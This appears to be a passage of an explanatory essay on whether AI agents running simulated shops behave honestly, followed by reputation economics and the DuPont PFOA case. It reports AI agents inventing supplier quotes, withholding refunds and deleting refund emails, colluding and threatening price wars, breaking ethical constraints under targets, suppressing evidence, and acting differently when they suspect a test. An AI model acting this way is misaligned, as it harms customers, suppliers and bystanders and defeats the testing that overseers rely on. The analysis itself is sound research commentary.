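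One weakness of the simulation might reward lying, because its suppliers lower their prices in response to invented quotes. Opus 5.5 saved about a quarter of the price of soda by inventing a $1.00 quote, and Opus 4.6 saved 40% with a made-up story about loyalty. Opus 4.7, which also lied, negotiated prices about half of what Opus 4.8 paid. GPT-6 Astra made more money than every model that lied, without inventing anything, but perhaps it would have made even more by lying. A fair test would run the same model twice and forbid it to lie the second time.

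Withholding refunds probably affects profit less than buying well does. The $655 that GPT-5.6 Sol withheld comes to about $109 per game, if it also played six games, while the difference between good and bad buyers is thousands of dollars. OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 struggled because it trusted its suppliers too much, Futurism reports. It bought soda at $2.40 a can and paid one supplier that had already gone out of business. A business that makes mistakes this large has more to gain from better purchasing than from cheating its customers, so the profit motive alone gives it little reason to start by withholding refunds. Once an agent buys well, withholding refunds is one of the remaining ways to save money.

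### When thinking costs money

Soltes and Jung's study covers 20 models, more than any of Andon Labs' reports. The models include Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, a Chinese model. Each agent started with $500 and some chips and sodas, and worked either alone or in a market with three others. The agents told customers that a defect was normal variation in the product, or cited nonexistent return policies. Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate and unambiguous. The Harvard Gazette describes the pattern as broad but doesn't give misconduct rates for individual models, so it isn't clear how many of the 20 behaved well.

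Soltes and Jung worked with Andon Labs and used the same kind of simulated business, so their study is not fully independent of Andon Labs' results. If the simulation makes agents behave worse than they otherwise would, both sets of results share that flaw. The paper is still under peer review.

The agents had to pay for their thinking, and they stopped considering most refund requests. Soltes sees this as the same short-sightedness and bias that people show.

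The agents may instead have been saving money by deleting the emails unread. Andon Labs puts the cost of running Opus 5.5 for one simulated year at $476, or between 8 and 16 cents per message. If Soltes and Jung's agents paid anything like that, spending a few messages on a $3.50 refund would have cost perhaps a tenth of the refund. An agent has a reason to spend that if it might pay the refund, but not if it will refuse whatever the customer writes. So if unpaid refunds have no consequences, deleting the emails is the most profitable policy, and the agents had no bias to correct. If angry customers do stay away later, Soltes is right and the agents were short-sighted.

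### Targets at work and people outside the deal

Everyone in the vending simulation is a customer, a supplier or a competitor. The simulation therefore shows how agents treat the people they deal with, but hardly anything about externalities, because it has no bystanders for them to harm.

Another group of tests gives agents ordinary office work with a performance target that conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety constraint. ODCV-Bench, by Miles Li and colleagues at McGill University, contains 40 such scenarios, each in two versions. In one, the instructions command the agent to break the constraint. In the other, they only pressure it to hit the target, so if it breaks the constraint, it does so without being told to. The second version is closer to an operator typing "maximise profit" with no further instructions.

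*Frontier AI agents violate ethical constraints 30–50% of time* tested twelve models and found violation rates from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine of the twelve between 30% and 50%. Although Gemini 3 Pro was one of the most capable models tested, it had the highest rate and frequently escalated to severe misconduct to meet its targets. When the researchers separately asked models to judge such actions, the models often recognised the actions as unethical. This fits Bostrom's claim that an intelligent agent can understand morality without being moved by it.

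Every scenario puts a target in conflict with a constraint, and most ordinary work doesn't, so a model that breaks the constraint in 40% of these scenarios won't misbehave in 40% of its ordinary tasks. The difference between models is more informative, since they all faced the same scenarios, and the worst broke the constraint about 55 times as often as the best. The models in the study date from early 2026 or before, so the ranking is weak evidence about those on sale now.

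*I must delete the evidence* put 16 models through a whistleblower test in which the people at risk have no dealings with the agent, so they can't ask for a refund or write a bad review. If the agent suppresses the evidence, customers don't hear of the crime either, and the company keeps its reputation. An agent that aimed only to protect that reputation would therefore have a reason to delete the files.

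### Do the agents know that it isn't real?

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often noticed that they were in a simulation. An agent that would never cheat a real customer might cheat a simulated one, much as people lie to their friends in card games. This objection probably gets stronger as models improve. According to Futurism, Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, told Sky News that models used to be in a "slightly dreamy, confused state" but now have a good grasp of their situation.

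But knowing about the test can also improve a model's behaviour. Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about which punishments the designers might have programmed into the simulation, and avoided collusion for that reason. It might have been less careful in a real business. So the simulated results could overstate one model's misconduct and understate another's, and nobody can correct for this without knowing what each model believed at the time.

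A deployed agent receives its orders, emails and bank balance as text, just as an agent in Vending-Bench does, so pointing out that a card game is different doesn't help much either. If a slightly odd email leads the agent to conclude that its real customers are simulated, it will treat them as it treats simulated customers. An operator therefore needs an agent that behaves well even when it is unsure whether its customers are real.

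### Training, and what operators leave out

When models get the same instructions but behave differently, the difference must come from the models themselves, mostly from their training. Andon Labs proposes that models learn to want to misbehave if their training rewards it, but don't like to think of themselves as bad, so they find excuses. The first part agrees with what El and Zou found when they trained models for sales. The second part is much harder to test, since a model may write excuses simply because people do.

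Even if training explains the differences, operators choose the models. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earns 93% as much. An operator who switches to Sol to save $706 gets an agent that lies to suppliers under the same instructions. Unlike the participants who cheated in Köbis and colleagues' studies, this operator needn't intend anything dishonest. The operator sees a healthy balance and has no particular reason to read the emails to wholesalers that contain the lies.

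TechRepublic recommends that operators explicitly tell agents not to make false claims, coordinate prices or refuse valid refunds. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which a clear instruction not to coerce anyone reduced the worst escalation in every model tested. But similar instructions didn't reliably eliminate dishonesty in the studies by Köbis and colleagues or by El and Zou. Prohibitions also cover only what the operator thought of, so a list that bans false quotes and cartels might not cover what to do about a supplier's duplicate shipment.

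### Real customers and real money

AI agents have run real vending machines for more than a year. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), by that month they were running seven in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, deciding what to stock, where to buy it and what to charge. The best known is the shop in Anthropic's office, where customers talked to the agent over the company's internal chat and could ask it to order things.

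Another shop, in the offices of the Wall Street Journal, failed because of its agent's bad judgement rather than ruthlessness. Anthropic and the newspaper's journalists set it up in December 2025 with $1,000 and two agents, one to run the kiosk and one to act as its chief executive. The task was much the same as in the simulated shops, but the shop agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and Futurism reports that these decisions ruined the business. An agent with such poor judgement would do badly for its owner whether or not it cared about its customers.

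The comparison with Opus 4.6 is not quite fair. The newsroom agent was an earlier model, and its customers were journalists running what Futurism calls a test, whereas Opus 4.6's simulated customers mostly buy drinks and occasionally complain. The newsroom agent's seemingly better behaviour could be due to the older model, the real customers or incompetence.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses instead of running a vending machine, and try to make a profit from them in the real world. Andon Labs lists 15 businesses, including services that offer same-day funeral programmes, next-morning translations and proof that Santa has visited. All 15 have lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and together they have made 12 sales. With so few customers, the agents have had little opportunity to cheat anyone, so their record can't yet confirm or refute what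 the simulations found.

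## When does reputation make good conduct the profitable choice?

A business with hardly any customers loses little when they leave. Suppose instead that an AI agent runs a shop that earns $100 a month from regulars who trust it. One month, it could make some extra money by cheating them, say by selling stale drinks as fresh. If they found out, the shop would earn only $20 a month from then on. An agent that cares only about money has to weigh the one-time gain against the risk of losing $80 every month afterward.

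Let H be the honest monthly income, L the income after exposure, G the one-off gain from cheating, p the chance of exposure and d the discount factor. Exposure costs the agent H − L in every later month. Next month's loss counts as d(H − L) today, the loss in the month after as d²(H − L), and so on. Since d + d² + d³ + … adds up to d/(1 − d), cheating does not pay when

G ≤ p × (H − L) × d/(1 − d)

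This is the deterrence condition. If d is 0.95, exposure costs the shop $80 × 19 = $1,520 in present value, and with a 50% chance of exposure the expected loss is $760. The agent turns down any gain from cheating up to $760, more than seven months' income, even though it gives no weight to its customers' interests. The limit is the same for an agent that plans to cheat every month until customers notice, because it faces the same choice each month.

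| Case | p | H − L | d/(1 − d) | Largest gain the agent turns down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 0.5 | $80 | 19 | $760 |
| Customers seldom find out | 0.1 | $80 | 19 | $152 |
| The agent is impatient (d = 0.5) | 0.5 | $80 | 1 | $40 |
| Customers find out but go on buying (L = H) | 0.5 | $0 | 19 | $0 |

The result is very sensitive to patience. A discount factor of 0.95 a month is rather impatient. An interest rate of 5% a year implies a factor of about 0.996 a month, which would raise the limit to roughly $9,800. The discount factor must also account for the chance that the shop closes. If that chance is 10% each month, d falls from 0.95 to 0.855 and the limit falls from $760 to $236.

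The last row of the table may describe Vending-Bench, where treating customers badly may not reduce sales. If so, the limit there is zero no matter how much people complain. An agent that withholds refunds in the simulation might still pay them in the shop from the starting case, where a 1-in-400 chance of exposure costs $3.80 on average, more than a $3.50 refund.

### From a bad act to a lost sale

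Misconduct has consequences for the agent only if someone notices it and traces it to the agent, the record lasts, and the people who learn of it can withhold something the agent wants.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market in which reputation works perfectly. No court enforces promises, and managers care only about wealth. But consumers know which firm they are buying from, and if it cheats one of them, all the others know by the next period. They never forget, and they all stop buying from that firm. The deterrence condition can be used to quantify how real customers fall short of this.

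The value of p depends on how often customers notice misconduct and how often they can trace it to the seller. If they notice half of all misconduct and can trace half of what they notice, p is 0.25 and the limit is $380 instead of $760. Customers can also blame the wrong seller. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers can't tell whose product they got, the whole industry loses sales. Suppose customers who get a stale drink from one of ten identical vending machines react by buying $80 a month less from all ten together. The machine that sold the stale drink loses only $8 a month, and its limit drops to $76. The other nine each lose the same amount, although they sold no stale drinks.

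Even when people do find out, they may find out late. Cheating by a pension fund, for example, takes longer to discover than cheating by a restaurant. Shapiro (1982) argued in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputation can work only imperfectly, because it rewards good quality only after a lag. The lag gives a cheat time to repeat the offence. If customers can learn the truth only once a year, the agent can cheat twelve times before it risks anything, and it will do so if it gains more than about $47 a month. (The calculation is the same as before, with d¹² in place of d.)

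Customers also have to remember the record. The limit falls from $760 to about $349 if they forget after a year, and to $108 if they forget after three months. New customers who never heard of the record have much the same effect, and so do firms that can easily change their names. Klein and Leffler rule out this last possibility by assuming that a firm that has cheated cannot start again in the same industry.

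The people who learn of the harm then need something to withhold. Customers can stop buying, lenders can refuse credit, and suppliers can demand payment in advance. But the people downstream of the polluting factory have nothing to withhold, so they need its customers to act for them.

The factory earned 18 more a period by ignoring the harm than by counting it in full. If customers who hear of the harm leave for good, the factory then has no reason to clean up and keeps earning the extra 18, so the lost business must outweigh that gain to deter it. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.95, the factory cuts its output only if exposure would cost it at least 19.9 a period in lost business, or about 40% of its profit. Customers would have to be very determined to boycott on that scale for the sake of strangers.

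By contrast, a boycott that lowers profit by about 1.1 a period, a little over 2%, is enough to make buying the filter profitable, since the filter costs 1 and prevents 20 of harm. Reputation therefore works like the slight concern for others that led an agent to buy the filter but hardly change its output. It can protect third parties from harm that is cheap to prevent, provided some customers care.

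### Where the stake comes from

The agent stands to lose H − L each period, which has so far been $80. The main result of Klein and Leffler's model is that this loss may be zero, even when customers are perfectly informed and never forget.

Suppose a shop sells 100 bottles of water a month. A fresh bottle costs it $1 and a stale one $0.60, and customers can't tell which they are getting until they have paid. If competition pushes the price down to $1, an honest shop makes no profit, so it would lose nothing if customers left. Selling stale water at that price would make it $40 once, so it cheats. Customers expect this and refuse to pay more than $0.60, and nobody sells fresh water even though many people would gladly have paid for it.

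A higher price can make honesty more profitable than cheating. At $1.03 a bottle, the honest shop earns $3 a month. If it cheats and everyone finds out, it loses future income worth $57, which is more than the $40 it would make by cheating. The smallest premium that deters cheating is just over 2 cents a bottle, but it rises to 21 cents if there is only a 10% chance that customers find out. Klein and Leffler call the premium "protection money" that consumers pay to make the firm keep its promises. They also show that it must be higher when interest rates are higher, or when buyers can detect less before they pay.

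A higher price also makes cheating more lucrative, because a cheat can earn the premium on extra sales. Klein and Leffler find that some premium will still be large enough to deter cheating unless cheating lets the firm expand enormously. At an interest rate of 5% per period, the increase in output would have to be more than 20 times what the honest firm sells. They consider this exceptional, and it surely is for hamburgers or appliance motors. A software seller can serve twenty times as many customers without building anything, so it might come closer to the exception if it could find the buyers.

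In the model, competitors attracted by the premium can't eliminate it by cutting prices, as they normally would, because customers take a suspiciously low price as a sign of low quality. Firms compete instead by spending on things that become worthless if they lose their reputation, such as a logo, an expensive sign, a carpet cut to fit one particular shop, or advertising. Even when an advertisement contains no information about the product, customers can see that the firm has paid for something it would lose by cheating them.

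Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise found that the premium a trusted firm charges removes its incentive to cut quality and repays it for building its reputation. So a firm whose prices exceed its costs may just be recovering that investment rather than making an unusually large profit.

Fierce price competition can therefore weaken reputation's restraint on sellers. Customers in Vending-Bench Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a seller there can't charge extra for being trustworthy and has no premium to lose by behaving badly.

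A good reputation also increases the amount an agent can take. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models AI agents whose reputation attracts more business, including money or tasks that others entrust to them. An agent can stay honest, or it can grab part of what it currently handles and start again with a damaged record. Suppose an agent's business grows tenfold, and the amount it would have to grab for dishonesty to pay rises from $760 to $7,600. If the amount it can grab also grows tenfold, the agent is as tempted as before. Reputation would restrain it better if a record became harder to rebuild as it got longer, so that the loss from dishonesty grew faster than the gain.

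Gatta and colleagues also consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if its misconduct is exposed. In the shop, a $500 deposit with an even chance of exposure adds $250 to the limit, whether or not any customers leave. This is closer to a fine than to a reputational loss. Tying up money also makes honest work less profitable and can change how much effort the agent puts into it.

### Why a selfish agent imitates a decent one

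The deterrence condition assumes that customers leave when they learn of misconduct. They might leave because they have learned something about what kind of agent they are dealing with. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines reputation as the beliefs that others hold about an agent's unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour.

The definition matters most when everyone knows that the relationship will end, as it does after one year in Vending-Bench. In the last period there is no future income to protect, so a selfish agent cheats. Customers expect this and don't buy. Good conduct in the period before therefore earns the agent nothing, so it cheats then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If everyone is sure that the agent is selfish, no reputation forms. The economist Reinhard Selten found this conclusion so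 hard to believe that he presented it as a paradox, using the example of a chain store that faces a series of competitors in different towns.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by making competitors slightly unsure what kind of store they face. In their model, an ordinary store loses money when it cuts prices to fight a competitor, but there is a small chance that this store prefers to fight. The ordinary store then fights early competitors at a loss, because giving in even once would prove that it is ordinary and draw all the remaining competitors into the market.

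The same reasoning applies to decency. Suppose a seller makes $1 from a fair sale and $2 from cheating. A customer gains $1 from a fair sale and loses $1 if cheated, so buys only if they think the chance of fair treatment is at least one half. Twenty customers come one after another, and each can see how the seller treated the earlier ones. At the start, they think there is a 10% chance that the seller is decent and never cheats, and a 90% chance that it is selfish.

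| Sales left, including this one | Belief that the seller is decent, after only fair sales | Chance that a selfish seller is fair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 78% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |

For most of the game customers buy from someone they think is probably selfish, and they are right to, because a selfish seller treats them fairly too. Cheating now would earn it an extra $1 and end all its later sales. Near the end there are fewer sales left to lose, and it starts to take its chances. (The customers waver as well: with three or fewer sales left, each is exactly undecided and buys half the time.)

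Very little doubt about an agent's motives is enough for reputation to affect its conduct. Kreps and Wilson calculate that a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store enjoys fighting keeps competitors out as long as more than ten remain. They credit Milgrom with the point that even if everyone privately knows an agent is selfish, acting as if it weren't can still be worthwhile when they aren't sure that the others know.

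Milgrom and Roberts reached similar results with a slightly different doubt: competitors think the firm might be following a fixed rule instead of maximising profit. In their model, a firm will pay more to keep its reputation when it is more patient or has more encounters ahead of it. Kreps and Wilson find that a sufficiently impatient store gives in to the first competitor. Impatient agents therefore reveal their selfishness early, so patient selfish agents are the hardest to tell from decent ones.

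But both papers are about a reputation for aggression. The store keeps competitors out by hurting the first few, and its customers get less choice. Claude Opus 4.8 appealed to the same fear when it threatened a price war against agents that left the agreed price. Reputation pushes an agent towards whatever others will reward or give in to, so it leads to decent conduct only if the people who can withhold something from the agent want decency. Kreps and Wilson admit that the result depends on which doubt the model assumes, and they suspect that a clever choice of doubt can make such an analysis produce "whatever one wishes".

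### Honest until it is worth lying

In the table, the customers' belief stays at 10% through sixteen fair sales in a row, because a selfish seller would have made those sales fairly too. The next three fair sales raise the belief to 50%, because a selfish seller might well have cheated in them. A good record is weak evidence of good motives when bad motives would have led to it too, and more of the same kind of record doesn't help.

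Cheating can also become attractive before the end of a relationship, when enough is at stake. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an adviser who might be a friend or an enemy of the person who relies on the advice. The enemy tells the truth for a while, since each accurate report makes the next one easier to believe. When a decision is important enough, it lies and gives up its credibility.

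The first shop's agent would do the same. Its limit is $760, so if it gets a hundred chances to make $50 by cheating, it turns them all down. If a supplier then accidentally overpays it by $2,000, it keeps the money, even though nothing in its record suggests that it will. The same reasoning is behind the worry about an AI that behaves well until it is strong.

People can sensibly start with small deals and increase the size as trust grows. This will expose an impatient cheat while little is at stake, but a patient one will act honestly in every small deal. Its motives can be judged only from how it acted when cheating would have been profitable, and most records contain few such cases, partly because people try not to create them.

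An ordinary good record is still decent evidence of how the agent will behave as long as the gains, the chance of exposure and the future income stay about the same. Someone buying a cold drink doesn't need to know more than that. Problems arise when people rely on a record from one situation in a different one.

### When people see conduct only imperfectly

So far we have assumed that customers who find out about misconduct are certain it occurred. In practice, they may not be able to tell whether a drink is bad because the shop was careless or because the bottle was faulty. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that this kind of uncertainty eventually destroys a reputation for conduct that goes against the agent's immediate interests.

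Suppose that 10% of a careful shop's drinks turn out bad, and 15% of a careless shop's. Customers are 99% sure that the shop is careful. One bad drink could easily be chance, so it lowers their confidence only to about 98.5%, and being careless today costs the shop almost nothing. But if the shop is careless for 1,000 drinks and 150 of them are bad, the odds are about 2,000 to 1 that it is careless.

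Cripps and colleagues explain, for the simplest kind of equilibrium, why even a clever selfish shop that sees this can't always be careful. If customers expected even a selfish shop to be careful, they would put every bad drink down to bad luck. A bad drink would then not damage the shop's reputation, so a selfish shop would have no reason to be careful. It must therefore be careless some of the time, and customers slowly learn this from its results. The problem goes away when customers see conduct perfectly, because a single lapse then proves that the shop is selfish.

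The theorem establishes that customers eventually learn the truth, but not how soon, and a patient agent can do very well in the meantime. Some restraint remains even after they learn it, because they can still respond to bad results by buying less, much as in the deterrence condition. In an example from Cripps and colleagues, this is enough to keep an agent that everyone knows to be selfish behaving well half the time.

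Reputations seem to last only if people keep getting new reasons to doubt what kind of agent they are dealing with. For example, when customers think a shop may have changed hands, they start paying attention to bad drinks again, so whoever owns the shop has a reason to be careful.

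## How do firms weigh reputation against gain?

A company's share price depends on how much investors expect it to earn. If misconduct will drive away customers, the price should fall as soon as investors hear about it. Economists use that fall to estimate reputational loss.

### How to measure a lost reputation

Researchers first find the day on which the news came out. They estimate how the company's shares usually move with the rest of the market, and from this they work out what the price would have been without the news. The company is worth less than that for several reasons. It has to pay fines and damages, and it may have to give up a profitable practice. Whatever part of the fall these don't explain is the reputational loss:

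reputational loss = unexpected fall in market value − fines and damages − profit from misconduct that must stop

Suppose an insurer worth £1 billion has sold customers policies they didn't need. When the regulator announces this, the insurer's shares fall by 2.5% although the market rises by 0.5%. If the shares normally move in step with the market, the news has cost the insurer 3% of its value.

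| Item | £ million |
| --- | --- |
| Unexpected fall in market value | 30 |
| Fine | 2 |
| Compensation to customers | 5 |
| Future profit from the sales that must stop | 8 |
| Reputational loss (what is left) | 15 |

This loss is 7.5 times the fine but only about twice the fine and compensation together, so the ratio depends on whether compensation is counted. The method also relies on investors' guesses, so the estimate is too high if they fear a boycott that never comes and too low if they fail to foresee a slow loss of customers.

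### Cheated customers and investors

Jonathan Karpoff, D. Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that the authorities had disciplined for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. If false accounts inflate the value of a company's shares by $1, the shares should lose that dollar when the truth comes out, whatever anyone thinks of the company's honesty. On average, the companies lost another $3.08 for each dollar of inflated value. Expected legal penalties account for only $0.36 of this further loss. Lost reputation accounts for nearly all the rest, which is over 7.5 times as much as the penalties. Karpoff explains in a University of Washington announcement that the largest losses arise because companies that cheat lose customers and have to pay more to raise money.

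Bad news about American companies tends to come out over several years, starting with an investigation and ending with a penalty or a lawsuit, so its effect on the share price is hard to isolate. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied Britain, where the effect was easier to isolate. Between 2001 and January 2011, British financial regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished a case, then published the offence, the fine and any compensation together. Investors there hardly ever sued. Of 341 announcements, Armour and colleagues kept 40. They dropped individuals, unlisted companies and every case in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else might have moved the price.

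| Average, as a share of market value | Unexpected change in share price over three days | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |
| Customers or investors harmed (26) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Third parties harmed (14) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0% | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

The average reputational loss was about nine times the average fine. The paper's conclusion gives the loss as nine times the fines and compensation combined, but the ratio calculated from the paper's figures is about five. The fine can be a small part of what a firm pays in a case. For example, a subsidiary of Lloyds paid a £1 million fine for mis-selling mortgage policies and £140 million in compensation.

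These estimates don't subtract the profit firms lost when they had to stop the misconduct. Armour and colleagues instead checked whether offences that clearly raised profits, such as mis-selling, led to larger losses than offences that didn't, such as weak protection of customers' data. They found no difference, but 26 cases is a small sample for this comparison.

Companies that cheat the people they deal with can lose a lot, but only if someone finds out. Those that harmed customers or investors lost 2.62% of their value in total. If a bank thinks it has a one in ten chance of being found out, its expected loss is 0.26% of its value, so a practice that earns more than that is still profitable.

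### Outsiders with nothing to withhold

Share prices rose slightly when the harm fell on outsiders, but the rise could have been chance. Armour and colleagues conclude that such cases cause no reputational loss, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 14 cases. Their results are consistent with anything from a loss of nearly 2% to a gain of nearly 3%. Half of the cases were failures to report trades properly to the regulator, which few customers would mind even if they heard about it.

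Pollution is a better test, because it is easy to see why people would mind. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies did lose market value when they broke environmental laws, but only about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties. Companies with larger penalties lost more. An asset manager's summary, Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, puts the sample at 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. In more recent data, share prices fell less and the reputational loss was again too small to distinguish from zero. (Wehrly worked on both studies.)

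In the deterrence condition, the largest gain that a company turns down depends on H − L, the income it loses in each period after exposure. A customer who learns that her insurer sells useless policies has reason to fear that hers is one of them. But when a factory that makes frying pans pollutes a river, its pans are as good as before. If everyone keeps buying them after learning of the pollution, H − L is zero and reputation does not deter the company from polluting.

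Only the law is left to make harm to third parties expensive for firms. A VoxEU column on the British results therefore argues that regulators should set much higher penalties for it than for harm to customers or investors. In the British sample, companies that wronged third parties paid 0.19% of their value on average, while those that wronged customers or investors paid 0.31% and also lost their reputation.

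### What DuPont knew in 1984

In a 2022 survey of leading financial economists, 47% denied that profit maximisation causes significant harm to outsiders, while 30% agreed that it does. Shapira and Zingales (2026) cite the survey in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* and contrast it with the case of DuPont, one of America's oldest and most respected companies.

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. PFOA doesn't break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. By 2003, DuPont's West Virginia plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the Ohio River, the air, and landfills that leaked it into wells.

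Thousands of internal documents released through later lawsuits show what the company knew. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1979 its laboratory reported that the chemical killed dogs. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, told DuPont about a study in which rat fetuses exposed to PFOA developed defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who worked with the chemical, and two of the babies had birth defects in the same places. It moved its female workers out of the unit but told neither the authorities nor the people living near the plant.

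In 1984 the company sent employees to collect tap water from their homes and from public fountains in the area. The samples contained PFOA. In May the heads of nine business units met to decide whether to stop using it, keep using it but incinerate the emissions, or continue as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They continued as before, and the company more than doubled its production of PFOA.

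The documents don't prove that anyone consciously decided to hurt people. A memo on the meeting records a consensus that long-term, low exposure was not a health hazard, though the memo leaves out important facts. But DuPont also avoided learning more. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

DuPont took far more care of its employees than of its neighbours. It had set very low limits for exposure to PFOA at work, and executives were assured in 1984 that the plant was meeting them. The memo contains no such limits or assurances for the community. A company that cared mainly about its counterparties would be expected to act this way, since employees can leave, complain or sue, while the neighbours didn't know that the chemical existed. DuPont may also have thought that the workers were in more danger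 because they handled PFOA directly.

### Did polluting pay?

Shapira and Zingales estimated what each choice was worth at the time of the meeting. They discounted later sums to 1984, much as the deterrence condition discounts future income.

| Value in 1984 | $ million |
| --- | --- |
| DuPont's profit from continuing to use PFOA | about 1,100 |
| Harm to the health of people nearby | 369 |
| Cost of the incinerator | 18.8 |
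| Legal penalties and settlements up to 2017 | about 100 |

The figure for harm is deliberately low. It counts medical costs and deaths from six diseases among 70,000 people in the most exposed water districts, and leaves out environmental damage and harm to people further away. Even so, it is almost 20 times the cost of the incinerator. The ratio is nearly the same for the factory filter, which an agent with only slight concern for others would buy. The incinerator would probably not have prevented all the harm, but it could have prevented much less and still been worth its cost.

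DuPont eventually paid over $1.1 billion. The largest sums were $107 million to settle a lawsuit over drinking water in 2005, about $350 million for a health study and medical monitoring agreed to in the same case, and $670 million to settle about 3,500 personal claims in 2017. But in 1984, when safe government debt earned 9.8% a year, a company would have needed to invest only about $31 million to cover the $670 million due 33 years later. By the same calculation, it would have needed about $66 million to cover the 2005 payments.

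The incinerator would have saved DuPont roughly $100 million if the pollution was discovered and nothing otherwise, so it was worth buying only if the chance of discovery was above 19%.

This threshold is approximate. The $18.8 million cost effectively assumes that the incinerator runs forever. If it had run only until 2013, it would have cost about $15 million, and the threshold would be about 15%. Payments after 2017 change the threshold little, since even another $1 billion paid in 2025 would be worth only about $22 million in 1984. Reputational loss might change it more. Shapira and Zingales set that loss to zero for this calculation, but if DuPont had expected to lose $100 million in 1984 money on top of the legal penalties, the threshold would fall to about 9%.

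Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's managers believed the chance of exposure was lower than that. Companies had evidently been withholding a lot of information about chemical risks. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered in 1991 to reduce the penalties for reporting such risks late, it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

Shapira and Zingales also list four unlikely events that led to the payments. First, the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, found a lawyer through a family connection. The lawyer, Robert Bilott, normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files. Second, DuPont's managers had written frank emails without realising that the company's servers kept them. Third, West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people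 to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Fourth, Bilott's team spent settlement money on a huge health study, paying each participant $400 for a blood test and an interview. If each event had a 50% chance, all four together had about a 6% chance.

But this is only the chance of exposure by one route. Another lawyer or a scientist might have uncovered the pollution some other way, so the total chance was higher. However, exposure would probably have cost DuPont much less without the emails and the study. The calculation is convincing evidence that polluting could have been profitable, but weaker evidence that DuPont's managers had good reason in 1984 to expect a profit.

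### Why law and reputation both failed

DuPont's managers expected lawsuits over PFOA, which was the company's "number one legal issue" according to documents from the period. The lawsuits came, but too late to outweigh the cost of preventing the harm, partly because the company worked to delay them. It numbered the copies of a 1994 memo on PFOA and had the recipients return them for shredding. An in-house lawyer held workshops on how to avoid creating written evidence.

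Regulators also depended on information that companies kept secret. A 1976 law on toxic chemicals let those already in use stay on the market, and the EPA could restrict them only with evidence of a substantial risk. The companies held most of that evidence. DuPont reported PFOA under several different names. It had set its own safe limit for the community at 1 part per billion, and when it found more than that, it raised the limit to 150 parts per billion. The state official who signed a first agreement with DuPont later joined the consultants DuPont hired to carry it out.

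Reputation failed at an earlier step, because for decades hardly anyone outside the industry knew of anything to hold against DuPont. The plant was the biggest employer in the area and a major advertiser, and local journalists didn't want to cover the story. People at the Tennants' own church shunned them. National newspapers took an interest only after the lawsuits had produced documents they could safely quote. A public relations firm proposed that DuPont sponsor reassuring papers and hire leading scientists, partly to keep those scientists from testifying for the other side.

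When the news came out, it did little damage to the reputations of the people who had run the company. By 2003, when the press began to pay serious attention, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no coverage that connected the other ten with PFOA. Chad Holliday, chief executive for most of the 2000s, went on to chair the boards of Bank of America and Shell, which praised his commitment to sustainability.

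Shortly before DuPont lost the first of the personal injury trials, it distanced itself from the problem by splitting off the business that had used PFOA as a separate company, Chemours. From then on, it referred journalists to Chemours. A judge had warned that the split wouldn't necessarily protect DuPont from the claims, but it may have done more to protect the company's reputation with the public.

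Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harm that is delayed, dispersed and uncertain. These differences affect p and the delay before any penalty, whereas the studies of share prices concern H − L, which depends on what customers do once they know. In DuPont's case, p was low and the delay was long, so reputation gave the neighbours less protection.

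### When harm to outsiders does cost a firm

One case can't show how often this happens, and Shapira and Zingales don't claim it does. They chose DuPont because a rich company with a good reputation seemed among the least likely to behave this way.

The studies of share prices also include only companies that broke the rules and got caught. A company whose customers care strongly about pollution has the most reason not to pollute, so it rarely appears in the data. The average loss among offenders may therefore understate what a more careful company would lose if it were caught breaking them.

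There is some evidence that customers and investors do react. Shapira and Zingales point to a 2023 article in Chicago Booth Review that describes a consumer backlash against companies after pollution scandals. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) cites several older studies to support the view that investors may penalise firms that reveal poor environmental performance. But in one of those studies, by Karpoff and colleagues (2005), the penalty from investors was no larger than the firms' legal costs. Investors who sell a polluter's shares may therefore be expecting fines rather than disapproval from customers.

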